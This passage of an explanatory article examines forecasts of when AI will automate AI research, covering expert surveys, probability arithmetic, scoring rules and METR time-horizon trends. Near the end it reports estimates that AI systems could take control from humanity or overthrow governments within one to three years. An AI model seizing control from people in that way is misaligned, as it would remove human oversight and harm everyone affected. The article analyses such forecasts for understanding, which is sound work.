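AI Impacts also asked researchers how likely they found an argument for an intelligence explosion to be "broadly correct". The argument is that if AI systems do "nearly all research and development", improvements in AI will speed up technological progress, including further progress in AI. This feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times as fast in less than five years.

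In both 2022 and 2023, the median answer was "even chance", which the questionnaire defined as 41–60%. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) gives the full range of answers from 2016:

| Chance that the argument is broadly correct | Share of respondents in 2016 |
|---|---|
| Quite likely (81–100%) | 12% |
| Likely (61–80%) | 17% |
| About even (41–60%) | 21% |
| Unlikely (21–40%) | 24% |
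| Quite unlikely (0–20%) | 26% |

Grace and colleagues report the same median for 2016, but barely, because half of that year's respondents thought the argument unlikely or quite unlikely. Another 29% thought it likely or quite likely.

It is easy to read too much into these answers. The argument is about nearly all research, not only AI research, and about technology in general. The argument is only that the loop "could" make progress ten times faster, so a person can accept it without expecting that to happen. It also includes no date, so someone who expects AI systems to take over research in 2090 can rate it as highly as someone who expects this in 2028.

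Two further questions asked for probabilities. In 2023 the median respondent gave a 20% chance that global technological progress would increase dramatically within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and an 80% chance that it would within 30 years. The median respondent gave a 10% chance of AI vastly better than humans at every profession within two years of high-level machine intelligence, and a 60% chance within 30, similar to what Müller and Bostrom had found. Grace and colleagues conclude that the median respondent did not expect an intelligence explosion but gave it a substantial probability.

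These answers are hard to reconcile with the dates for jobs. thezvi doubted that respondents could expect AI systems to do AI research for two generations while the world stayed normal. If progress became ten times faster, the next fifty years would contain five centuries of progress at the old pace, yet by the respondents' dates machines would still be unable to do some jobs at the end. Someone could defend this combination by rejecting the feedback argument, or by supposing that a few physical jobs are extraordinarily hard to automate. It seems more likely that many respondents answered each question without checking their answers against each other.

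### A 10% chance by 2027 and a median of 2047

The combined forecast from AI Impacts' 2023 survey was a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability, such as 10% by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2080. AI Impacts fitted a smooth curve, called a gamma distribution, to each person's three points to estimate a probability for any year. It then averaged everyone's probabilities for each year. If three researchers give chances of 60%, 10% and 2% for 2030, the combined forecast for that year is 24%, although two of the three gave 10% or less.

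A minority with short timelines can account for much of the average probability given to early dates. Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the 2023 answers for AI Impacts and published the raw figures in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* Among respondents asked for the chance of high-level machine intelligence within ten years, the median answer was 10% but the average was 18%. At least 15% gave a chance of 50% or more, and at least 15% gave zero.

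But disagreement between researchers is only part of the explanation, because individual researchers also spread their predictions over decades. People asked to name a number of years gave median answers of 5 years for a 10% chance, 20 years for a 50% chance and 50 years for a 90% chance. Someone can consistently think that success within five years is unlikely but far from impossible, and that serious obstacles could take half a century to overcome.

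The combined forecast reached 20% in 2031, 50% in 2047 and 80% in 2110. The probability therefore rose by about 2.5 percentage points a year until 2031, just under 2 points a year from then until 2047, and about half a point a year from 2047 to 2110. The median was as late as 2047 because so much of the probability lay in the long tail after it. Reading 2047 as the year when researchers expect this to happen is a serious mistake, because the forecast gave a typical year before 2031 a higher chance than a typical year around 2047.

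High-level machine intelligence covers every task, including those of AI researchers, so anyone who gives it a 10% chance by 2027 should give the automation of AI research at least the same chance by then. A 10% chance of something so consequential is enough to take it seriously for many purposes. But when the question was worded in terms of occupations instead of tasks, respondents gave a 10% chance that every job would be automated only by 2037.

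### How the wording changes the date

"Every task" and "every occupation" describe almost the same event, since an occupation is made up of tasks, but researchers' forecasts for "every occupation" were later in all four surveys. The gap was 75 years in 2016, 104 in 2022, 69 in 2023 and 56 in the fourth survey.

Grace and colleagues do not know why respondents gave later dates for the occupation version. They mention two differences between the versions besides the definitions. Only the task version told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. The occupation version came after questions about truck drivers, surgeons, salespeople and AI researchers, and after a request to name a job that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases may have made full automation seem further away. Some respondents may also not have considered the two events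 equivalent, because they may have pictured computer work when they read "every task" and plumbers and nurses when they read "every occupation".

The format of the question also affected the answers. AI Impacts randomly assigned half of the respondents to give years for a set of probabilities, and the other half to give probabilities for a set of years, so the two groups should have held the same views on average. But in 2023, the year with a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence was 17 years away for the group that gave years and 34 years away for the group that gave probabilities. The published date of 2047 combines both groups' answers. It would have been about 2040 if AI Impacts had used only the first format, and about 2057 if it had used only the second.

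The effect is just as clear in the raw answers. People who were asked how many years it would take for the chance to reach 50% typically said 20. Other people were asked for the chance within 20 years, and their median answer was 30%. Their median reached 50% only for the question about 40 years.

These effects cast more doubt on the dates than on the trend. The questions have stayed almost identical from year to year, so any bias from the wording should be similar each time. Even the higher of the two 2023 figures, 34 years, was below the combined 37 years from 2022. We can be fairly confident that researchers came to expect high-level machine intelligence sooner, but it is much less clear which year they expect it in, or whether most of them have a settled view.

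Analysts' choices also affect the combined forecast. Adamczewski replaced the gamma curves, which often miss one of a person's three points, with curves that pass through all three, but this made little difference. The forecast changed far more when he took the median of everyone's probabilities for each year instead of the average, and merged the two versions of the question into one forecast.

| Question | Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
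|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every task | Average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Every occupation | Average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both together | Median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His recalculation for occupations gives 2110, slightly earlier than the published 2116.)

Averaging produces a date as late as 2843 because some people give very low probabilities however far ahead they look, which holds the average down for centuries. A median is unaffected by how extreme those answers are, so the merged forecast reaches 80% sooner than either of the others, although it starts later than the one for tasks. Neither method is clearly right. Adamczewski had only moderate confidence that merging the questions was an improvement, and very low confidence that the median was better than the average.

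He was more certain that nobody should reduce the results to a single year. He suggests saying that researchers give a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103, and adding how much they disagree. The middle half of respondents gave probabilities from 1% to 60% for 2048. A larger sample makes the estimate of the average more precise but does not shrink that range, so the narrow band around the curve in the published chart does not show that researchers agree.

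Articles that give a date from the 2023 survey usually give only the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 articles that cited the survey and found seven that gave either date. Six gave only the date for tasks, 2047, and one also gave the date for occupations, 2116.

### Who is missing from the sample

In 2022, 17% of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. The rate fell to 15% in 2023 and to 10% in the fourth survey. A commenter on Grace's *Survey of 2,778 AI authors* (2024) argued that researchers who are not worried about AI may have ignored the invitation, and would have answered differently.

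AI Impacts replies that such rates are normal for a survey of this size, which is true but does not show the sample is unbiased. Its other replies are better. The invitation did not mention risk, and 95% of those who answered at least one question in 2023 finished the survey, so few people left when they saw what it was about. Respondents who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median chance of human extinction or a similar catastrophe as the whole sample, 5%.

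That last check covers only views about danger, so the sample could still be skewed on dates. The best evidence on dates is that people who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the overall rate and expected high-level machine intelligence sooner. If everyone had answered, the forecast date would probably have been a little earlier.

A more serious gap for forecasting the automation of AI research is the survey's coverage of staff at the leading AI companies. These companies now publish less at the venues from which AI Impacts draws its list, and Portfolio reports that the people who ran the fourth survey think company researchers are probably under-represented. These researchers can see unreleased models and know how much of their own work AI already does. They also work for companies that profit from high expectations, so including more of them would probably make the forecast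 date earlier, but not necessarily more accurate.

### Can AI researchers forecast AI?

Knowing how to train a model is different from knowing when models will be able to do a given job. Grace and colleagues accept this objection, noting that experts in many subjects have forecast poorly and that the survey answers differ too widely for most of them to be close to the truth. Only 7.6% of the 2023 respondents said they had thought extensively about when smarter-than-human AI would arrive.

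Their defence is that the average of many rough guesses can be fairly accurate even when most of the guesses are bad. This works when people's errors cancel out. But some errors don't, because the wording of a question can shift thousands of answers in the same direction, and adding respondents would not correct that.

AI Impacts' second defence of the surveys is that guessing is unavoidable. A government that decides to regulate AI slowly is already assuming a date, even if it doesn't name one, and the guesses of well-informed people are often better than an unstated assumption. Grace adds that the forecasts are unlikely to be highly reliable and that people should treat them as rough estimates. Even so, the surveys show that expecting a near date is not a fringe view in the field, though they don't justify certainty about one.

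The answers are also old. Researchers completed the fourth survey 21 months before its results came out. At that time, OpenAI had not yet reported having an automated research intern, and Claude was not yet writing most of Anthropic's code. Judgements about AI can go out of date much faster. Grace and colleagues recall that a widely read report of April 2024 described AI as trailing humans in competition mathematics. Three months later, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof reached silver-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

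A survey taken now might well give an earlier date than 2042, since the date moved earlier by 13 years and then by five in the last two rounds. But the size of the change is hard to predict and could be small if researchers had already expected systems like those of 2026.

*Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI*, an article on the Romanian technology site Playtech, describes a newer poll of 103 AI researchers that Cybernews conducted in October 2026. About 26% said that AI systems could already help build better versions of themselves, which could then continue the process with little human involvement. Another 21% expected this within two years, while 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. The sample is small, and "little human involvement" is a much weaker requirement than machines doing an AI researcher's whole job better and more cheaply than people.

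## How do forecasters state an outcome that may not happen?

The Cybernews poll counted how many researchers chose each period for self-improving AI. A single forecaster can similarly divide 100% among the periods in which an event might happen, keeping a share for the possibility that it never does. Statisticians call this a probability distribution, and most of the single dates people quote from forecasts are summaries of one.

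### One forecast, several dates

In December 2026, an imaginary forecaster might divide up the chance of full automation of AI research like this:

| Period | Chance in this period | Chance by the end of it |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 12% | 12% |
| 2028 | 14% | 26% |
| 2029 | 11% | 37% |
| 2030 | 8% | 45% |
| 2031 | 6% | 51% |
| 2032–2041 | 24% | 75% |
| After 2041, or never | 25% | – |

The forecaster's median is 2031, the year in which the running total of probability passes 50%. The most likely single year is 2028. The median is later because the forecast, like AI Impacts' combined forecast, has a long tail, with a probability of 2.4% a year from 2032 to 2041. The forecast has no average date because it includes the possibility that the outcome never happens.

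If the forecaster wrote a scenario, they would have to pick one year for the breakthrough. They would probably pick 2028, with an 86% chance of being wrong. Kokotajlo and Alexander's *AI 2027* is a detailed story in which AI progress accelerates until superintelligence, AI far better than people at almost everything, arrives by the end of 2027. That year is part of the story, and Kokotajlo's own forecast has changed independently of it. According to FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* (2026), he and his colleague Eli Lifland moved their dates later during 2025 and earlier again in early 2026.

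Few people publish a whole probability distribution, but two points on it are enough for some useful arithmetic. In *Automating AI Research*, published in May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark forecast automation, which he defined as one of the most advanced models being able to train its own successor with no human involvement. He gave it a chance of about 30% by the end of 2027 and about 60% by the end of 2028.

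Clark's 60% includes the 30% he gave to the period before 2028, so he gave 2028 itself a 30% chance and left 40% for later years or never. If he considers every month of 2028 equally likely, his median is around the end of August that year.

If 2027 passes without the event, the 30% for that period is gone, and only 70% remains. Of those 70 points, 30 belong to 2028, so the chance for 2028 becomes:

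(0.60 − 0.30) / (1 − 0.30) = 0.43

If AI research were not automated by the end of 2027, the chance of automation during 2028 would rise from 30% to 43%, but the chance of automation by the end of 2028 would fall from 60% to 43%. Anyone still quoting Clark's 60% in January 2028 would therefore be overstating his forecast. This calculation assumes that people learn nothing else during 2027. In practice, they would also have a year of evidence about how close AI systems had come to automating research.

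Clark writes that if automation has not happened by the end of 2028, that will have revealed a fundamental deficiency in current methods, and people will have to invent something new. The chance could then fall from 43% for 2028 to a much lower figure for 2029. Somebody who expects steady improvement to close the remaining gap would instead raise the chance each year.

### Forecasting acceleration

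Clark's figures leave open whether progress would speed up once AI systems could do the research. METR and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, asked about this in a pilot survey in August 2025. They surveyed eight people with experience forecasting AI and ten superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions on general topics. Only one of the eight AI forecasters had a doctorate in computer science, and three others had done machine learning research.

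The question concerned "effective compute", which combines computing power with how efficiently models use it. If a company doubles the computing power for a model and also finds methods that need half as much for the same result, effective compute grows fourfold. Participants estimated the chance that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it did in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024, which would be at least a threefold acceleration.

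The median forecast was 20% among the experts and 8% among the superforecasters. METR called the outcome "plausible but unlikely", which is clearer than most uses of "plausible" because it appears alongside the numbers.

Participants then gave conditional forecasts, meaning how likely they thought the same acceleration would be if some other event happened first. One such event was tests showing that AI systems did better than human researchers at open-ended research projects lasting a month. In that case, the experts' median forecast was 20.5% and the superforecasters' was 18%. METR concluded that results on the month-long projects would resolve most of the disagreement between the two groups. The gap shrank from 12 percentage points to 2.5, but almost entirely because the superforecasters changed their forecasts.

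A conditional forecast also limits what a consistent person can believe about the condition. Someone who gives acceleration an 8% chance overall, and 18% if AI systems pass the month-long test, cannot give the systems more than a 44% chance of passing, because 44% of 18% already comes to 8%. For the experts, the test result would have changed almost nothing. They may have expected AI systems to pass anyway, or doubted that passing would matter much. (These are rough inferences, since the median answers to two questions can come from different people.)

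The experts changed their forecasts much more under a stronger condition. If a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the experts thought progress would more likely than not triple in speed. Some superforecasters remained much more sceptical, and could accept something close to full automation of AI research while still doubting such a speed-up.

The two groups disagreed even more about the consequences. METR asked about four extreme events, including a halving or doubling of the world's energy consumption in one year. The superforecasters' median probability was below 0.5% for each event, and the experts' was above 18%. The gap remained when both groups were told to assume a threefold or even tenfold acceleration.

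With eight experts, the median lies midway between the fourth and fifth answers, so it can shift if one person changes their mind. METR called the results only suggestive, and noted that participants' answers to several questions differed by a factor of thousands or more. Their written explanations also showed that some had understood the question differently, despite the careful definition.

### Forecasting general AI

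The Forecasting Research Institute also runs a much larger survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which regularly questions AI scientists, economists, policy researchers, people in industry, superforecasters and members of the public. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives the panel's answers from April and May 2026 on artificial general intelligence (AGI).

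For this question, AGI meant a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system could cost no more than five times as much as human labour. Like high-level machine intelligence, AGI in this sense would include the automation of most AI research, which could also come before AGI.

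The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most panelists would agree that AGI existed. Experts then gave a year on the assumption that this happened, and the median was 2050. It is tempting to report this as a 50% chance of AGI by 2050, but the remaining 20% has to go somewhere. Multiplying each conditional figure by 80% gives approximate overall chances:

| Year | Chance by then, if AGI arrives before 2100 | Overall chance by then |
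|---|---|---|
| 2039 | 25% | 20% |
| 2050 | 50% | 40% |
| 2065 | 75% | 60% |
| 2099 | 100% | 80% |

The overall median is therefore in the late 2050s. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a conditional median of 2047.

These dates don't show how uncertain each expert is. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found that disagreement between experts accounted for about half of the variation in the panel's forecasts, and each expert's own uncertainty accounted for the other half. They also found that most experts forecast much slower progress than AI company leaders' warnings about imminent superintelligence imply.

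An earlier panel question shows how reporting a forecast can change its meaning. In the summer of 2025, the Institute described slow, moderate and rapid scenarios for general AI progress by the end of 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI systems do years of research in days or weeks and outcompete any human software engineer. Panelists predicted what percentage of the panel would eventually choose each scenario as the best match for reality. The average expert answered 23% for the rapid scenario.

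The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* originally presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress. Bouchard (2025) objected in *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's "Longitudinal Expert AI Panel" survey* that a predicted share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote might be 90% sure that the candidate will win.

Two experts could answer 23% and mean different things. One thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so fast that nearly the whole panel will choose "rapid", and a 77% chance that almost nobody will, so this answer is close to a probability of rapid progress. The other is sure that the evidence in 2030 will be ambiguous and that about a quarter of the panel will choose "rapid", so this answer is a prediction about how people will disagree.

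Connacher Murphy, one of the panel's organisers, defended asking people to predict one another's later judgements because it lets the Institute reward accuracy on a question that has no objective answer. But he accepted that the wording of the results needed changing. By December 2025, the Institute had changed it to say that the average expert expected 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario. The 2026 AGI question also depends on the panel's later opinion, but forecasters answer it with the probability that a majority will agree.

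Bouchard also complained that even the slow scenario was ambitious. In it, AI systems could do about half of the freelance software jobs that take a person eight hours, and robots could load a dishwasher in some homes. Because the question offered nothing slower, people might have taken this as the least that could happen. Murphy replied that "best match" also covered slower worlds, and that some panelists thought the slow scenario had already come true. The Institute corrected the reporting, but measuring how much the choice of scenarios affected the answers would require a second version of the question with a slower option.

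### Forecasts that move

A survey records opinions at one moment, whereas people who enter probabilities or dates on the website Metaculus can revise them until a question closes. The site combines their answers into a community forecast. FutureSearch, a forecasting company, compared how the Metaculus forecast and those of 14 named people and organisations had changed since 2023. It treated them all as forecasts of general AI, defined as the point when AI can do most purely cognitive work better, faster and more cheaply than people, but admits that this definition fits some of them only loosely.

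Between 2023 and early 2025, most of the dates moved earlier. During 2025, the Metaculus community and several individuals, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, moved their dates later, and only one person moved to an earlier date. Between January and April 2026, everyone who changed their forecast moved it earlier. These people follow the same news and read one another's work, so their agreement on the direction is weaker evidence than the same number of independent changes would be.

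A Metaculus forecast also depends on the question's exact resolution criteria. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* complains that forecasters on such sites try to exploit those criteria. If a particular set of tests can settle a question about "general AI", the question may resolve years before anybody stops employing researchers.

Interviews show more about people's reasons and less about the probabilities they assign. *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026) reports interviews with 25 researchers, held in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at leading AI companies, nine were at universities, and the rest came from other companies and nonprofits. The interviews covered automation and the acceleration that might follow.

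Seventeen of the 25 researchers described a similar route to automation, in which AI systems become very good at coding, then take over parts of AI research, and finally run the whole research cycle. Their predictions about what happens next diverged, and university researchers were more sceptical of explosive growth than those at the leading companies. All but two of the 25 were comfortable discussing an intelligence explosion as if it were the natural consequence of automating AI research, though they disagreed about when it would come and how fast it would be.

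Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research among the most severe and urgent risks from AI, but a person can make that judgement while thinking the event fairly unlikely. The sample also favoured people who already took the subject seriously. Field and colleagues found some participants by searching for papers on terms such as "intelligence explosion", and others through personal contacts and recommendations. They invited 182 people, and fewer than one in seven took part. The interviews are a good guide to researchers' arguments, but they don't show that 80% of the field sees the risk this way.

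### How individuals put it in November 2026

In November 2026, METR published findings from inside Anthropic that led several prominent forecasters to predict earlier dates. The AI Futures Project now thought a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz agreed that forecasts should move earlier but thought some people were overreacting.

Paul Christiano, who runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation, gave a more alarming account in an interview with Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*. Later that month, Kokotajlo discussed his forecast with Ege Erdil, a more sceptical researcher at Google DeepMind. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, published the conversation. The four gave these figures:

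| Forecaster | Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|---|
| thezvi | Automation: a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | Under 50%, though not far under |
| Kokotajlo | Automation: AI systems do all AI research in 2027 | Slightly over 50% |
| Christiano | General AI: superintelligence within a year, if companies do not slow down | About 33% |
| Erdil | Acceleration: an intelligence explosion from better software within three years | 10–20% |
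| Kokotajlo | Acceleration: the same explosion | Over 50% |

thezvi worried that people were treating superintelligence in 2027 as a baseline, the future that a plan takes for granted, when it was only a possibility. He thought that giving it a negligible chance would also be a clear mistake. A plan that needs more time than 2027 allows is a bad plan, he wrote, and so is one that fails if nothing dramatic happens that year. The difference between a baseline and a possibility is therefore not the same as the difference between likely and unlikely. Even an outcome with a 60% chance makes a poor baseline if the plan has no answer for the other 40%.

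He gave some of his other odds only in words. He would be surprised but not shocked if nothing close to a superhuman AI researcher existed by the end of 2028, assuming nobody slowed AI development. If that means a 20% chance, and his figure for 2027 is 45%, then the same arithmetic that gives 43% for Clark gives about a 64% chance that such a system arrives in 2028 if none arrives in 2027, but both inputs are guesses about what he meant. He also called it a "realistic possibility, although unlikely" that humanity could lose control of its future during 2027, but those two terms stand for different ranges on the British yardstick.

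Christiano's one in three is lower than thezvi's figure, but it is for a more demanding outcome. He expects superintelligence to come from automated AI research, so he presumably gives automation within the year more than a one in three chance. Much of his alarm is about what he thinks would follow. He put the risk of AI systems taking control from humanity within a year closer to 10% than to 1%, and said it would be significantly higher if developers pressed ahead at full speed.

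In his lectures that month, he said there was a "high risk" of such a takeover within three years. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) records his explanation of the phrase: he has no quantitative model of the event and no set of similar past events from which to calculate a rate, so any number is somebody's subjective opinion. That caution applies to all the figures in the table, though they are still easier to compare than "high risk".

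Headlines tend to leave out the probability. Patel titled the interview with the claim that "we could be 12 months away" from AI systems able to overthrow the government. That is true given Christiano's probability of one in three, but it would be just as true at one in thirty. In *Timelines are getting crazy short*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) was more careful, writing that nothing was certain but that an imminent intelligence explosion was worth taking very seriously. He gave no probability either.

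Erdil doubts the feedback loop. An explosion driven by software alone would require AI systems to keep finding better methods, with a roughly fixed supply of chips and data, for long enough to bring, say, ten years of progress in six months. He thinks the evidence is too weak to give this a high probability. Patel reports 2040 as his median for "full automation", which is consistent with his 10–20% chance of an explosion within three years. On Patel's account, Erdil and Kokotajlo agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that society needed a sensible plan in either case.

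Forecasters need to state their deadline as carefully as their odds. Erdil spoke of the next three years, which would end in November 2029, while Patel's written introduction describes the disagreement as being about what happens "before 2029". Kokotajlo expects automation in 2027 or 2028, so if it comes slightly later than that, the extra 11 months could decide who was right.

Christiano's condition, that AI companies do not slow down, creates another difficulty because, as Astral Codex Ten points out, a conditional forecast does not measure cause and effect. The chance of a recession if a party wins an election does not measure the effect of its victory on the economy, because the same events might influence both. Similarly, companies are more likely to slow down if their systems start to look dangerous, so the futures without a slowdown include many in which progress had stalled and nobody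 saw any need for one. Comparing the odds of superintelligence with and without a slowdown would therefore not show how much a slowdown had achieved.

### Keeping score

The Brier score is a common way to score a forecast. It is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

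Suppose one person gives a 10% chance that AI systems will do all AI research by a certain date, and another gives 60%.

| Forecast | Score if it happens | Score if it does not |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | (0.1 − 1)² = 0.81 | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |
| 60% | (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16 | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |

A lower Brier score is better, so the forecaster who said 60% does better if the event happens, and the one who said 10% does better if it does not. Scoring simple yes-or-no answers would rank them the same way, but the Brier score also penalizes misplaced confidence. The forecaster who said 10% gets a much worse score when wrong than the one who said 60%.

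The Brier score, where lower is better, also rewards honesty. A forecaster who believes an outcome has a 60% chance can expect an average score of 0.24 by saying 60%, 0.49 by saying 10% to look cautious, and 0.40 by saying 100% to get attention.

As with Kent's forecast about Yugoslavia, one outcome cannot show which forecaster had the better judgement. If both seemed equally credible beforehand, and one of them must have had the right odds, then seeing the event happen should raise confidence in the second forecaster from 50% to about 86%, because the second thought it six times as likely as the first did. If the event doesn't happen, confidence in the first should rise only to about 69%. Either result is some evidence, but it leaves real doubt about whom to trust on the next question.

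More questions make it easier to tell which of two forecasters is better, but even a large number may not settle it. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports a Metaculus contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. Over the summer, the professionals led by an average of 0.26 points per question, a margin far too small to distinguish from luck. Their lead had been statistically significant in three earlier seasons.

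A good score on questions like these may also be weak evidence of skill at forecasting a date ten years away. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the questions in one large forecasting benchmark have resolved, and that most of those were about the near future. Nobody has a long record of scored forecasts about the automation of AI research, because it can happen only once.

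Conditional forecasts are even harder to score. If AI companies do slow down in 2027, no one can score Christiano's one-in-three forecast, whatever happens afterwards. The same applies to answers to METR's conditional questions if AI systems do not pass the test of month-long projects in time.

Some people prefer to bet, such as a commenter on *AI 2027* who offered to stake up to $10,000 against short timelines. A bet makes people consider whether they mean what they say, but it works badly for this subject. People who expect a catastrophe soon after AGI have little reason to want money that arrives afterwards. A bet also reveals only which side of the odds someone is on, so a person who offers even money against an outcome might think its chance is 40% or 4%.

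### A record of errors in both directions

Predictions of human-level AI have a poor record. In 1965, Herbert Simon, a founder of AI research, predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person could do. By 1985 they were nowhere near it. Field and colleagues note that AI research still has a reputation for failing to deliver on massive promises.

More recently, Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months. He later said that this had come true at Anthropic, though not everywhere, and that people had read too much into the prediction. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, thezvi (2026) judged it clearly wrong. Whether it was wrong depends on whose code is counted, since 90% of one company's code is very different from 90% of the world's.

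Recent panels have more often underestimated progress, at least on benchmarks. In late 2025, the expert panel forecast the best AI score on a set of very hard programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed.

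That miss was smaller than it looks. The set had only 15 problems, so 33% meant solving five. According to a comment on the results, the four best earlier models had each solved one problem, but together they had solved three different ones, so GPT-5.2 added two to the number that some AI system could solve. Even so, the experts had expected the best score to take five years to reach 33%, and the Institute had found in earlier work that both experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on three other benchmarks.

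The panel's next forecast of this kind began to look too low even sooner. In April 2026, AI systems could complete software tasks of about an hour and a half with 80% reliability. The median expert expected this to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. On 8 May, before the survey had closed, METR added a model that reached 3.1 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute reported this result together with the forecasts.

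Individual forecasters have also underestimated how fast AI would improve. In 2025, Robert de Neufville wrote that AI systems could not compete with the best human forecasters on social and political questions. A year later, in *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he thought they were close. thezvi reports that Kokotajlo, whose forecasts were among the most aggressive, had given only about a 4% chance to trends accelerating as much as they did in 2026. In *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, thezvi (2026) quotes Christiano as saying that the most obvious error in his past predictions was underestimating how fast AI would move.

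These two kinds of error are compatible. Simon forecast when machines would be able to do every job, while the panel forecast test scores a few months or years ahead. AI systems can improve on tests faster than experts expect and still take longer than optimists expect to replace a whole profession. The panel's misses are a good reason to expect AI systems to master the next benchmark sooner than the panel's median forecast, but they don't show whether to change a forecast for full automation of AI research, or by how many years.

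Forecasters can try to correct for their own mistakes. FutureSearch points out that people who can predict which way they will revise a forecast should revise it now. If experts have repeatedly underestimated progress, they should already be giving earlier dates. But most dates had moved earlier in the two years before early 2025. A forecaster following that advice then might have moved their date earlier again, just before Metaculus and several of the best-known forecasters began moving theirs later.

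## How are dates worked out from capability trends?

Several of the forecasters who changed their predicted dates in 2025 and 2026 were extending a trend. They took a measure of what AI systems can do, estimated how fast it was rising, and worked out when it would be high enough for AI systems to take over AI research. They have most often used METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI system can complete at a given success rate, measured by how long a skilled person would need. To get a date from this, a forecaster has to assume how fast the time horizon will grow, how reliable the system must be, and how long a task it must be able to complete before a company could do without its researchers.

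### Measuring a time horizon

METR first hires professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, to complete tasks as fast as they can. For each task, it averages the times of the successful attempts. An AI agent then attempts the task six times, generally with the same instructions and tools as the professionals. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes more than a hundred tasks, all self-contained and with results that a computer can check.

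For each AI system, METR fits a logistic curve, which falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones. If *h* is the task length at which the system succeeds half the time, its chance of success on a task of length *t* is:

1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*b*)

The 50% time horizon is *h*, and *b* sets how steeply the success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 80% time horizon is the task length at which the same curve passes 80%. For a system with an *h* of 12 hours and a *b* of 0.6, the 80% horizon is about 1.2 hours, a tenth of the 50% horizon.

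A 12-hour horizon refers to tasks that take people 12 hours, and AI agents usually finish several times faster than people. The system also does not have an even chance of success on every 12-hour task. When METR put GPT-5's horizon at about 2 hours 17 minutes, the model always succeeded on roughly a third of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, rather than as a 1,000-hour task.

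The table lists 50% time horizons for some leading models. The first four are rounded values from Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*.

| Model | Date | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (early version) | March 2026 | at least 16 hours |

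(GPT-5's value is higher here than in the example above because METR later enlarged its set of tasks.)

The seven-month doubling time comes from *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure and traced it back to 2019. Doubling every seven months means growing 3.3-fold in a year. Most later estimates of the doubling time since 2024 are three to four months, and doubling every four months means growing eightfold in a year.

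The newest values are the least certain, because METR has few tasks hard enough to test the best systems. Its January 2026 set contained 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR (2026) had measured human times for only five of them and relied on estimates for the rest. METR now warns that any measurement above 16 hours is unreliable.

Even the 12-hour estimate for Opus 4.6 is rough. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives its 95% confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. If the true value was 12 hours, the best horizon doubled every three months between GPT-5 and Opus 4.6. If it was 5.3 hours, the horizon doubled about every seven months, which is no faster than the old trend, and if it was 66 hours, it doubled about every six weeks. Lee points out that this range makes it hard to tell whether the apparent acceleration of early 2026 was real.

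METR published a new version of its chart on 20 November 2026, with much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities are becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at tasks that need judgement than at coding.

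### One extrapolation in full

Suppose a forecaster wants to know when an AI system will have a 50% time horizon of one working month, or 167 hours. Opus 4.6 had a horizon of 12 hours in February 2026. The number of doublings needed is:

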